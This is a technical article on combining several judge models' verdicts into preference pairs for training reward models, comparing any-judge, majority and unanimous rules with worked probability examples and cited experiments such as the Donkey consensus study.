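# Building preference pairs from the choices of several judge models

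## From judges' choices to a trained reward model

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers of chat assistants use these scores to train a language model to give the kind of answers people want. The reward model learns to score from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one labelled better and the other worse. Paid annotators used to supply nearly all of these labels, but other language models now supply many of them, and a developer can have several models judge the same pair. Because the judges sometimes disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining their choices into one label. That rule determines which of the judges' mistakes end up in the reward model's training data.

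A judge model, or judge, is any model that a developer uses to evaluate or compare responses, which are called candidates. It may be a general-purpose chat model with suitable instructions or an existing reward model.

### Why judges, and why more than one

Much of the switch is due to cost. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a label from a strong model at under a cent. At those rates, labeling 100,000 pairs costs $100,000 or more with people, less than $1,000 with one judge model, and less than $4,000 with a panel of four.

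Cheap labels must also be good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one policy (the language model to be improved) on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then had people compare the results. For summaries, people preferred the human-label policy to a common baseline 73% of the time and the AI-label policy 71% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. People rated 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy.

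Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data is the reverse. Annotators make errors in all directions, and much of that error cancels out over many pairs. A judge model biased toward long answers has the same bias on every pair, so collecting more labels from it only repeats the error. A judge from another model family may at least have different biases.

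Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared a panel of three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI with GPT-4 alone. On the Natural Questions set, agreement with human graders was 0.76 for the panel and 0.63 for GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement. The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much. Its errors also varied less from one graded model to the next, with a standard deviation of 2.2 against 6.1 for the most erratic single judge. The gain over the panel's best member was much smaller, though. Anthropic's Haiku alone reached 0.75 on Natural Questions and beat the panel on another question set. Part of the case for a panel is that nobody knows beforehand which member will be best on a new task.

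Verga and colleagues were grading models, not labelling training data, where a second judge sometimes changes very little. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ran annotations from four judges through the same pair-building procedure, and 91.7% of the pairs kept their direction while only 1.2% reversed. The judges labelled correctness, completeness and faithfulness to sources separately, which probably leaves less room for taste than a request for an overall preference. A panel also cannot correct an error that all its members make, a risk that *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) raises alongside the benefits of pooling.

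### Three ways of asking a judge

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and there are three candidate answers: "Canberra", "Canberra" with a line of history added, and "Sydney". The meaning of a judge's rejection depends on how the developer phrases the question to the judge.

The developer can show the judge all three answers and ask for the single best. If the judge picks the longer answer, the short correct answer and the wrong one are both labeled "rejected", which means only that they did not come first. Judges that can only compare two responses can still be used to find a winner among more. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons for n candidates. In *JURIST* (2026), which trains small judges for computer code, the winner of each comparison gets one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. With four candidates,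 six comparisons cover every pair. A knockout needs fewer comparisons but identifies only the winner, since the second-best candidate may be eliminated in the first round.

Alternatively, the developer shows a judge one candidate at a time and asks whether it is acceptable. Both Canberra answers pass and "Sydney" fails. Here "rejected" means "below the judge's standard". A judge may well accept every candidate or none, and then its verdicts yield no pair for that prompt. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses accept-or-reject verdicts on database queries, with committees that accept a query only when every judge does. Other judges, such as one version of *J1* (2025), score the single response, and the developer can set a pass mark.

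Such scores can be too coarse to separate candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each and found that 67% of the possible comparisons ended in a tie. Choosing by score captured about 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. In a matched test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this share from 21.1% to 61.2%.

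The remaining way to ask is to show the judge two candidates and have it name the better one. "Rejected" now means only "worse than the other one", so a correct answer is rejected when both are correct, as with the two Canberra answers, and a wrong answer is chosen when both are wrong. Lee and colleagues gave the judge instructions, the source text and the two candidates, and read off the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because judges tend to favour one position, Lee and colleagues asked twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter version, which counts a win only if the same response wins in both orders and otherwise records a tie. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 10 with five candidates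 to 190 with twenty.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data has the same form whatever question the judges were asked. *Tulu 3* (2024), which details an openly published training recipe, defines it as a set of prompts with two responses each, where "some judge(s)" choose one response and label the other rejected. The usual notation is x for the prompt, y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one. The large datasets listed in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) include UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and a collection of about a million preferences for which a ready-made preference model called PairRM ranked the responses.

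When judges pick or accept candidates, the developer makes pairs by matching a positive candidate with a negative one for the same prompt. Two positives and three negatives give six pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and Lambert recounts that OpenAI's InstructGPT team saw reward models overfit when such pairs were scattered through the data. To prevent this, the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with many candidates did not count for more than the others.

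The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). To connect the numbers to the labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that y_w beats y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

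−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the reward model gives y_w a score of 2.0 and y_l a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20 in natural logarithms. If the judges had labelled the same pair the wrong way round, the difference would be −1.5, σ(−1.5) would be about 0.18, and the loss would be 1.70. The strength of the correction is proportional to one minus the σ value, which is 0.18 for the right label and 0.82 for the wrong one. For this pair, which the model already orders correctly, a wrong label therefore produces a correction about four and a half times as strong as a right one.

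The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The pair doesn't record whether the judges thought both responses were excellent or both were poor, or who did the judging. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the move to judges as replacing a human's probability of preferring one response with an AI's. The reward model then learns to predict the judges' choices, and it serves people well only to the extent that the judges do.

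### From the pairs to the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores each response, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

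where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has raised the log-probability of some response by 5. A score of 2.0 then counts as 1.5. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Developers could skip the reward model and have a judge score every response during training. Lee and colleagues did this with one small judge, and people preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model that had learned from the labels of a same-size judge. Using a panel of large judges this way would be expensive, because every judge would have to read everything the policy writes, whereas with a reward model the panel only has to label the training data once. A reward model can also fit a particular set of preferences more closely than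 an untrained judge. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model acting as a judge matched held-out UltraFeedback labels 67.75% of the time, while reward models trained on that dataset reached 73–74%.

There is another way to do without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy for a given reward is

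π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and the last term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

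−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The developer trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without reinforcement learning or scoring fresh responses. The policy also serves as its own reward model. Its implicit score for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training. If the policy has doubled the probability of y_w and halved that of y_l, the loss at β = 0.1 is about 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start. Wrong labels enter the loss exactly as before, and they again have the most influence on pairs that the implicit scores ranked correctly.

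Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed how DPO measures a response. Their loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the response. It uses the average log-probability per token, drops the frozen copy, and asks the winner to lead by a margin γ. The reason for the average is that it resembles what guides a model when it writes; after DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had the higher average on the winning side. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO won 44.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 test, after a correction for length, and DPO won 40.3%.

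The data behind that result came from a single judge. For each prompt, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses, scored them with PairRM, and kept the highest as y_w and the lowest as y_l, dropping the doubtful middle three. Performance improved significantly when they replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, so the quality of the judge matters for this approach too. Several experiments with panels of judges use DPO or SimPO and measure the finished policy, so their results mix the effect of the labels with the other effects of training.

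### Three rules for combining judges

Some panels score candidates instead of voting on them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judging the step-by-step work of AI agents, three judges score each candidate from 1 to 5, and the developers take the median. They then pair a high-scoring candidate with a lower-scoring one and keep the pair only if a direct comparison confirms the order. When judges pick or accept candidates instead, a developer can count how many judges chose each one. The three rules below differ in the count they require.

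| Rule | Positive if | Negative if | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-judge | at least one judge chose it | no judge chose it | nothing |
| Majority | more than half the judges chose it | half or fewer chose it | nothing |
| Unanimous | every judge chose it | no judge chose it | all other candidates |

Under the majority rule, y_w is whichever of the two responses more than half of the judges prefer. The unanimous rule keeps a pair only if all the judges prefer the same response, so it discards every disputed pair.

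## The any-judge rule worked through

Of the three rules, the any-judge rule asks the least of a winning response, since a single vote is enough. Let C be the set of candidates for one prompt, and let C_1, C_2, …, C_m be the sets that each of m judges chose from it. The positive set P is the union of the judges' choices,

P = C_1 ∪ C_2 ∪ … ∪ C_m,

and the negative set N holds every candidate that no judge chose. The preference pairs are all the combinations of a winner y_w from P and a loser y_l from N, written P × N.

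If the judges give scores and the developer sets a pass mark, the any-judge rule compares each candidate's highest score with the mark. The unanimous rule requires a positive's lowest score to pass. The median of three scores, which *Aligning Agents via Planning* uses, passes exactly when at least two of the three do, so it works as a majority rule.

Nobody seems to have published a use or a test of the any-judge rule on preference pairs, but there are similar methods. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026), three judges each pick at least five good sentences from a text. The procedure first takes the sentences that several judges picked, and adds others only if necessary to reach five. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) uses something like the reverse of the any-judge rule, in which one judge's "red" label is enough to mark an item red and the majority decides the remaining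 cases. This design did best of the four jury designs compared.

### One prompt, four candidates, three judges

Take the question about Australia's capital again, with a fourth candidate, and let three judges accept or reject each answer.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Votes | Any-judge label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Canberra" | accept | accept | accept | 3 | positive |
| B: "Canberra", with a line of history | accept | accept | reject | 2 | positive |
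| C: "Sydney" | reject | reject | accept | 1 | positive |
| D: "Melbourne" | reject | reject | reject | 0 | negative |

Here P is {A, B, C} and N is {D}, which gives three pairs: A over D, B over D and C over D. Candidate A had three votes and candidate C had one, but they have the same label, so the reward model cannot distinguish them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how developers working with human annotators often lost similar information when they reduced a ranking to a chosen and a rejected response and discarded the size of the difference.

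The pair C over D ranks one wrong answer above another, and it exists only because judge 3 made a mistake. The majority rule would have ranked A and B above C and D, giving four correct pairs. The unanimous rule would have kept only A over D.

Suppose judge 3 had accepted "Melbourne" as well. Then N would be empty and the prompt would give no pairs, even though the other two judges had separated right from wrong perfectly. A prompt also gives no pairs when every judge rejects every response, because P is then empty. The rule can therefore discard a lot of data. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to check the results of actions on a computer screen, sampled five responses for each of 880 inputs and sorted them by whether their verdict matched an audited label. Inputs with no response in one of the two pools dropped out, and 559 pairs remained, so at least 321 inputs produced no pairs.

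If there are only two candidates and each judge must pick one, the any-judge rule keeps exactly the same pairs as the unanimous rule, because any disagreement puts both candidates in P and leaves N empty. The two rules can differ only if there are at least three candidates or if judges may accept both or neither.

A prompt contributes |P| × |N| pairs. With four candidates, that is zero, three or four pairs, so the prompts that contribute any pairs count about equally. With sixteen candidates, an even split gives 64 pairs and a split of one against fifteen gives 15. Training on all the pairs therefore gives the most weight to prompts on which the panel accepted about half the candidates, though an even split is no reason to consider a prompt more important. The developer can average the loss within each prompt, as the InstructGPT team did, or cap the number of pairs. *Visual Preference Optimization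 with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps at most four pairs per instruction, choosing those with the largest difference in reward, and uses no response more than twice. To choose pairs this way under the any-judge rule, a developer has to keep the vote counts, because the pairs can't be ranked from the labels alone.

### Error rates with independent judges

How often are the labels right? Suppose every response is either good or bad, and a share g of them is good. Each of m judges accepts a good response with probability t and a bad one with probability f, and the judges make their mistakes independently. A good response becomes a negative only if all the judges reject it, which happens with probability (1 − t)^m. For a bad response the probability is (1 − f)^m. The purity of the two labels is therefore

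positives: g[1 − (1 − t)^m] / {g[1 − (1 − t)^m] + (1 − g)[1 − (1 − f)^m]},

negatives: (1 − g)(1 − f)^m / {(1 − g)(1 − f)^m + g(1 − t)^m}.

Suppose half the responses are good, and each of three judges independently accepts a good response with probability t = 0.7 and a bad one with probability f = 0.2. At least one judge accepts 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of the good responses and 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the bad ones, so 0.973/(0.973 + 0.488) = 67% of the positives are good. All three judges reject 51.2% of the bad responses and only 2.7% of the good ones, so 95% of the negatives are bad.

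Under the majority rule, a response needs two or three votes to be positive. Good responses get them with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%, and bad ones with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%, so 88% of the positives are good and 81% of the negatives are bad. Under the unanimous rule, 34.3% of the good responses and 0.8% of the bad ones are positive, so 98% of the positives are good. Its negatives are the same as the any-judge rule's, but it drops about 55% of all responses.

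A single judge would produce positives that are 78% pure and negatives that are 73% pure. When judges share errors, the purities under all three rules move back towards those figures. With three judges, the any-judge rule produces less pure positives than a single judge does, and adding judges makes them worse. Its positives are 60% pure with five judges and 53% pure with ten, which is hardly better than choosing responses at random. Its negatives become almost perfectly pure, but with ten judges only about 5% of responses are left in N. Under the majority rule, a larger panel improves both positives and negatives. With five judges, the positives are 94% pure and the negatives 85%.

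Clean negatives also depend on having many bad responses. If 90% of the responses are good, as they may be when a strong model answers easy prompts, only 68% of the any-judge negatives from the same three judges are bad.

A test on another kind of label shows the same trade-off with real models. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort speakers at city council meetings into officials and members of the public. They checked the results against human labels for 1,761 speakers. They ran the model in three ways and combined the answers.

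When Liu and colleagues called a speaker "public" if either of two methods did, 80% of the speakers with that label were members of the public. The share was 92% when both methods had to agree and 90% when a majority of all three did. Their figures imply the opposite order for speakers left with the label "official", of whom about 90% were officials under the either-method rule, 87% under the majority rule and 83% when both methods had to agree on "public". The differences are smaller than independent judges would produce, as expected when every method runs on the same model.

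### Pairs of two bad responses

A reward model trains on pairs, so the purity figures for winners and losers have to be multiplied. If the qualities of the two responses are independent, about 63% of any-judge pairs (0.666 × 0.950) have a good winner and a bad loser. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

| Rule | Good over bad | Good over good | Bad over bad | Bad over good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
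| Any-judge | 63% | 3% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Majority | 71% | 17% | 9% | 2.3% |
| Unanimous | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

The main fault of the any-judge rule is that both responses are bad in 32% of its pairs. Reversed pairs, which rank a bad response over a good one, make up under 2% of the data, slightly fewer than under the majority rule. A developer who checked only for reversals would therefore conclude that the any-judge rule was fine.

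A pair of bad responses doesn't necessarily teach a reward model anything false, since one bad response can be better than another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, points out that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions the model can learn. If chance alone decided the winner of each bad pair, pairs in opposite directions would cancel out over a large dataset and the model would learn no difference, so the pairs would waste computing time but do little other harm.

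Pairs of two wrong answers do harm when the winners share a feature that won over even one judge, because training then rewards that feature. Suppose all three judges accept a plainly worded wrong answer 10% of the time, but judge 3 accepts a confidently worded one 50% of the time. At least one judge then accepts 59.5% of the confident wrong answers and 27.1% of the plain ones. Given one answer of each kind, the any-judge rule makes a training pair 54% of the time, and the confident answer wins in four out of five of those pairs. If only such pairs determined the scores, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest when the confident answer scored about 1.4 points higher, because σ(1.4) is about 0.8. The majority rule favours the confident answer just as strongly when it makes a pair, but it makes one only 12% of the time.

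The 32% is probably too low, because the qualities of two responses to the same prompt are rarely independent. Hard prompts get mostly bad responses and easy prompts mostly good ones. If the three judges stay the same, but 20% of responses are good on half the prompts and 80% are good on the other half, then half of all responses are still good. Yet 48% of the any-judge pairs now have a bad response chosen over another bad one, while 45% have a good response chosen over a bad one. The hard prompts supply 69% of the pairs. Under the majority rule, the bad-over-bad share also rises, but only to 15%.

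Developers can filter these pairs out if they have another measure of quality. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* requires a winning response to meet a basic standard of correctness and a losing one to have definite flaws, however far apart their scores are. Under the any-judge rule, the winner needs only one judge's approval.

### Lenient judges

Judge models have had a much higher f than 0.2 in tests. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts f above 0.75.

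The any-judge rule would have done badly here. It labels an item negative only when all 14 judges reject it, which happened for only 2% of the invalid items. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so 10,000 items would have produced about 15 correct negatives. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items. The best voting rule that Jain and colleagues compared rejected an item when at least four judges voted against it. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid items and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

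A smaller problem is that nearly 10% of the judges' verdicts in their data were missing or unreadable, and the majority vote counted these against the item. The any-judge rule would do the same, since a judge that gives no readable verdict has not chosen the item. A developer should label a candidate negative only if every judge returned a readable verdict on it.

The computer-code judges in *Vibe Coding on Trial* were lenient as well. Some accepted nearly all the correct database queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. With three independent judges like that, the any-judge rule would accept 94% of the wrong queries. If half the queries were correct, about 52% of the positives would be correct. Each extra judge adds another chance to accept a query under this rule, whereas it added another chance to reject one in that experiment's unanimous committees.

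One lenient judge is enough to cause the problem. When judges differ, the share of bad responses that become negatives is the product of the judges' rejection rates. If two judges accept 20% of bad responses and a third accepts 75%, the share is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 16%, compared with 51% if all three accepted 20%. Judges also differ in practice. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three leading models checked the same statements. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. An any-judge rule would have passed at least 63.5%, however strict the other two models were. The benchmark used a majority vote, partly to reduce the effect of any one model's strictness.

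### The good response that nobody picks

So far, each judge could accept any number of candidates. If each judge must instead pick the single best one, the any-judge rule has a different fault. It makes a close second-best candidate a negative if no judge picks it.

If all three judges pick B, N contains the short correct answer A ("Canberra") and the wrong answers C ("Sydney") and D ("Melbourne"). If judge 3 picks C instead, P is {B, C} and N is {A, D}, which gives four pairs. B over D ranks a good answer above a bad one, B over A ranks one good answer above another, and C over D ranks one bad answer above another. C over A ranks a bad answer above a good one, so it trains the reward model to score "Sydney" above "Canberra".

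The values of t and f cannot describe this, because a good response's chance of being picked depends on its rivals. If two candidates are equally good and each judge chooses between them at random, all three judges pick the same one a quarter of the time, and the other becomes a negative. If one is slightly better and each judge picks it with probability 0.8, the runner-up gets no votes 0.8³ = 51% of the time. With five judges, that falls to 33%. Adding judges therefore reduces this error but lets more bad responses into the positives. Three judges can still pick at most three candidates, so if a strong model writes eight good answers, at least five become negatives.

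Landesberg gives an example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90, which is the right choice for Landesberg's purpose of showing a user one answer. When the picks are used as training labels, though, the other three candidates all become negatives, whether 0.70 means a decent answer or a useless one. The Bradley-Terry loss would also treat a win over a 0.89 the same as a win over a 0.10.

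One remedy is to let judges name more than one candidate. Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez (2018), in *Candidate labeling for crowd learning*, studied the same problem with simulated human annotators, who had to find the one correct label for an item. An annotator torn between two labels may pick the wrong one if forced to choose, but can include the right one by naming both. In one set of simulations with 32 possible labels, five annotators who could name several labels did as well as ten or more who had to name one.

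In those simulations, however, an annotator who named four labels gave each a quarter of a vote, so naming every label had no influence on the result. The any-judge rule has no such discount, so a judge that accepts everything leaves N empty and the prompt yields no pairs.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

In machine learning, positive and unlabelled data has positive labels on some examples and no labels on the rest, and a missing label doesn't show that an example is negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2020), gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed. A patient without a diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Training on such records as if "no diagnosis" meant "no disease" creates one-sided label noise, in which all the wrong labels are among the negatives.

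Single-pick judges that never pick a bad response produce this kind of data, in which every picked response is good and an unpicked one may be good or bad. Accept-or-reject judges under the any-judge rule produce nearly the opposite. In the three-judge example, 33% of the positives were wrong, but only 5% of the negatives were. The theory therefore helps mainly with the second-best problem.

Suppose every good example has the same probability c of getting a positive label. The probability that an example has a positive label is then c times the probability that it is good. With c = 0.6, two responses that are good with probability 0.9 and 0.5 would have positive labels with probability 0.54 and 0.30. These values are too low, but they still rank the responses correctly, and only the ranking matters for a reward model.

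A runner-up is less likely to get a label than a clear winner, so c is not constant. Bekker and Davis also cover this case, where good examples that look more like bad ones are less likely to get labels, and call it the "probabilistic gap". The order stays the same because better examples are more likely both to be good and to have a label.

The order can be wrong when labelling depends on something other than quality. People click on an advertisement partly because of its position on the page, and a judge may pick a response partly because it is long. A short, excellent answer can then be labelled less often than a long, mediocre one. Developers can correct for this only if they know how the probability of a label varies with length, and they usually don't. The guarantees also assume that every labelled example is truly positive, which is optimistic for judge models.

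A developer with single-pick data could adapt the survey's "two-step" methods, which treat an unlabelled example as negative only if it is very unlike the known positives, and then train on those reliable negatives. One version hides some known positives among the unlabelled examples as "spies", trains a classifier, and accepts as reliable negatives only the examples that score below the spies. Meng and colleagues do something roughly equivalent when they pair only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which leaves out the second-best candidate.

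*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies the same theory to judge models at a different stage. Its positives are human-verified preference labels, and its unlabelled pool contains labels from a judge alone, some of them wrong. It estimates how many of the pool's labels are right from how often the judge agrees with people on a held-out sample. The same audit could be run on a panel's pairs, whichever rule produced them.

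### When one vote should be enough

The best reason for the any-judge rule is that a lone judge is sometimes right. If one judge recognises an unusual but correct solution with probability 0.7 and the other two with probability 0.1 each, the any-judge rule labels it positive 76% of the time and the majority rule 14% of the time. The majority rule labels it negative otherwise, which trains the reward model to give low scores to correct responses that only a knowledgeable judge can recognise. The unanimous rule would at least drop most of these responses.

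Minority views are common enough for this to matter. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 21 judge models compare the two responses in each of 50,013 pairs. In 11,524 pairs (23%), at least a third of the definite votes went to the less popular response. The proportion ranged from 8% to 43% across the source datasets. Leaving out the two smallest models reduced the number of such pairs to 9,624, so some of this dissent was probably just poor judgement. The any-judge rule would have produced no preference pair from any of the 11,524, because it protects minority views only when judges choose among more than two responses.

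The any-judge rule also loses much less data than the unanimous rule. With the three judges of the main example, and again assuming independent qualities, 100 random pairs of responses to the same prompt yield about 39 training pairs under the any-judge rule and about 9 under the unanimous rule. Although the any-judge rule drops no candidates, the majority rule yields more pairs, 49, because its positives and negatives are closer to equal in number. Of those 49, 35 rank a good response above a bad one, compared with 25 of the any-judge rule's 39.

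The negatives may be clean partly because responses that every judge rejects are likely to be obviously bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals and miss subtler qualities such as truthfulness.

The balance between the two rules changes if the judges are strict. Suppose each of three judges accepts 40% of good responses and 2% of bad ones. A single vote is then strong evidence that a response is good, and 93% of the any-judge positives are good. About 76% of the any-judge pairs rank a good response over a bad one, and 6% rank one bad response over another. The majority rule labels 65% of the good responses negative, so only 60% of its pairs rank good over bad. From 100 random pairs of responses, the any-judge rule produces 37 good-over-bad pairs and the majority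 rule produces 18.

A developer can make judges stricter by instructing them, for example, to accept only answers they have verified step by step. To know whether this worked, the developer has to measure t and f, which requires human labels. Jain and colleagues could identify four votes as the best threshold for rejection only because people had already checked the feedback from six models, and annotating five of those took about 200 hours.

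## Pairs on which two, three or four judges agree: the Donkey experiment

When judges only compare two responses, the developer does not need to know how lenient each judge is. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, tested the unanimous rule on such comparisons by training language models only on pairs where all the judges agreed.

The Donkey dataset has 10,000 prompts with two responses each. GPT-4o wrote both responses, so they are usually close in quality. Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rated the average gap within a pair at 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with about 5.5 for pairs from UltraFeedback.

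One prompt asks for a safety review of construction plans, but none are attached. Both responses point this out and explain how to do such a review. One includes a sample report with two invented violations, and the other includes a step-by-step checklist and a report outline. Two publicly available reward models disagree on this pair. Skywork-Reward prefers the response with the sample report and ArmoRM prefers the one with the checklist, and neither judge is clearly wrong.

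Formally, each judge k turns the prompts into a set D_k of labelled pairs (x, y_w, y_l). If two judges disagree about a pair, it appears in their sets with y_w and y_l swapped, and the two versions count as different elements. The consensus set is the intersection

D_cons = D_1 ∩ D_2 ∩ … ∩ D_m,

and the rest of each judge's labels, D_k \ D_cons, form that judge's individual set. With two judges, the individual sets hold the same responses with opposite labels.

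The other judges agreed with Skywork-Reward on only 53% to 63% of the Donkey pairs, where chance would give 50%. On older datasets with wide quality gaps, reward models agree 80% to 90% of the time. Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM agreed on about 6,300 of the 10,000 pairs. Those 6,300 became the two-judge consensus set.

### Why close pairs split the judges

The same pattern appears when judges are compared with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the two models that had written the responses became further apart in strength. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measured the gap for each pair, using 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. A judge with 31 billion parameters picked the higher-rated argument 57% of the time when the two ratings were nearly equal and 95% of the time when they were far apart. For a judge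 with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 55% and 93%, so the much larger judge was hardly better on close pairs. Both judges' figures exclude pairs on which the judge declared a tie or changed its choice when the order was reversed.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. Reward model and judge scores followed the average human rating much less closely among responses of similar quality and among responses that people disagreed about. Human annotators also agree more on clear cases. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the more strongly a group of like-minded annotators preferred a response, the more likely another annotator was to agree with them.

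The unanimous rule therefore selects easy pairs as well as removing errors. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZooWork-ShopRanker*, had three judges compare 23,000 pairs of products that a shopping search engine had ranked next to each other. The judges could declare a tie, and a choice that changed with the order of the products also counted as an abstention. All three abstained on 12,350 pairs. At least two judges named a winner on 6,427 pairs, and they contradicted each other on only 139 of these, about 2%. A reward model, by contrast, gives each response a number, so one response nearly always scores higher, however small the difference. Many of the disputed Donkey pairs are probably near-ties that the judges could not report.

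It's also hard to find pairs that are both difficult and undisputed. When Xue and colleagues searched for pairs that their partly trained ranking model scored as almost equal, the share with a clear, agreed winner fell from 26% to 6%. Most of the new pairs contained two good products or two bad ones.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of the Donkey consensus labels are right. If every pair has a better response and each judge independently picks it with probability 0.755, two judges agree 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of the time, and 90% of the labels they agree on are right. If instead only 26% of the pairs have a clearly better response, which both judges choose, and the judges pick at random on the rest, they also agree 0.26 + 0.74/2 = 63% of the time, but 59% of the consensus labels come from random choices that happened to match.

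### Training on the consensus set

Yin and Shi used SimPO to train Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, on different versions of the labels. They then tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts. On both tests, a language model compares the policy's answers with those of another model.

| Labels used for training | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
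|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM | 6,300 | 52.2 | 59.5 | 55.9 |
| Skywork-Reward alone, reduced set | 6,000 | 47.2 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| ArmoRM alone, reduced set | 6,000 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward alone, full set | 10,000 | 48.2 | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| ArmoRM alone, full set | 10,000 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| Consensus, with random labels on disputed pairs | 10,000 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 54.6 |
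| Consensus, with every label reversed | 6,300 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

The base model averaged 42.6 before this training and 46.4 after training on random labels. Almost four points of improvement can therefore come from something other than the judges' preferences, perhaps from exposure to GPT-4o's answers. The model trained on consensus labels scored 9.5 points higher than the one trained on random labels, and the model trained on reversed labels scored 9.8 points lower, so many of the consensus labels must reflect differences in quality that also affect test scores.

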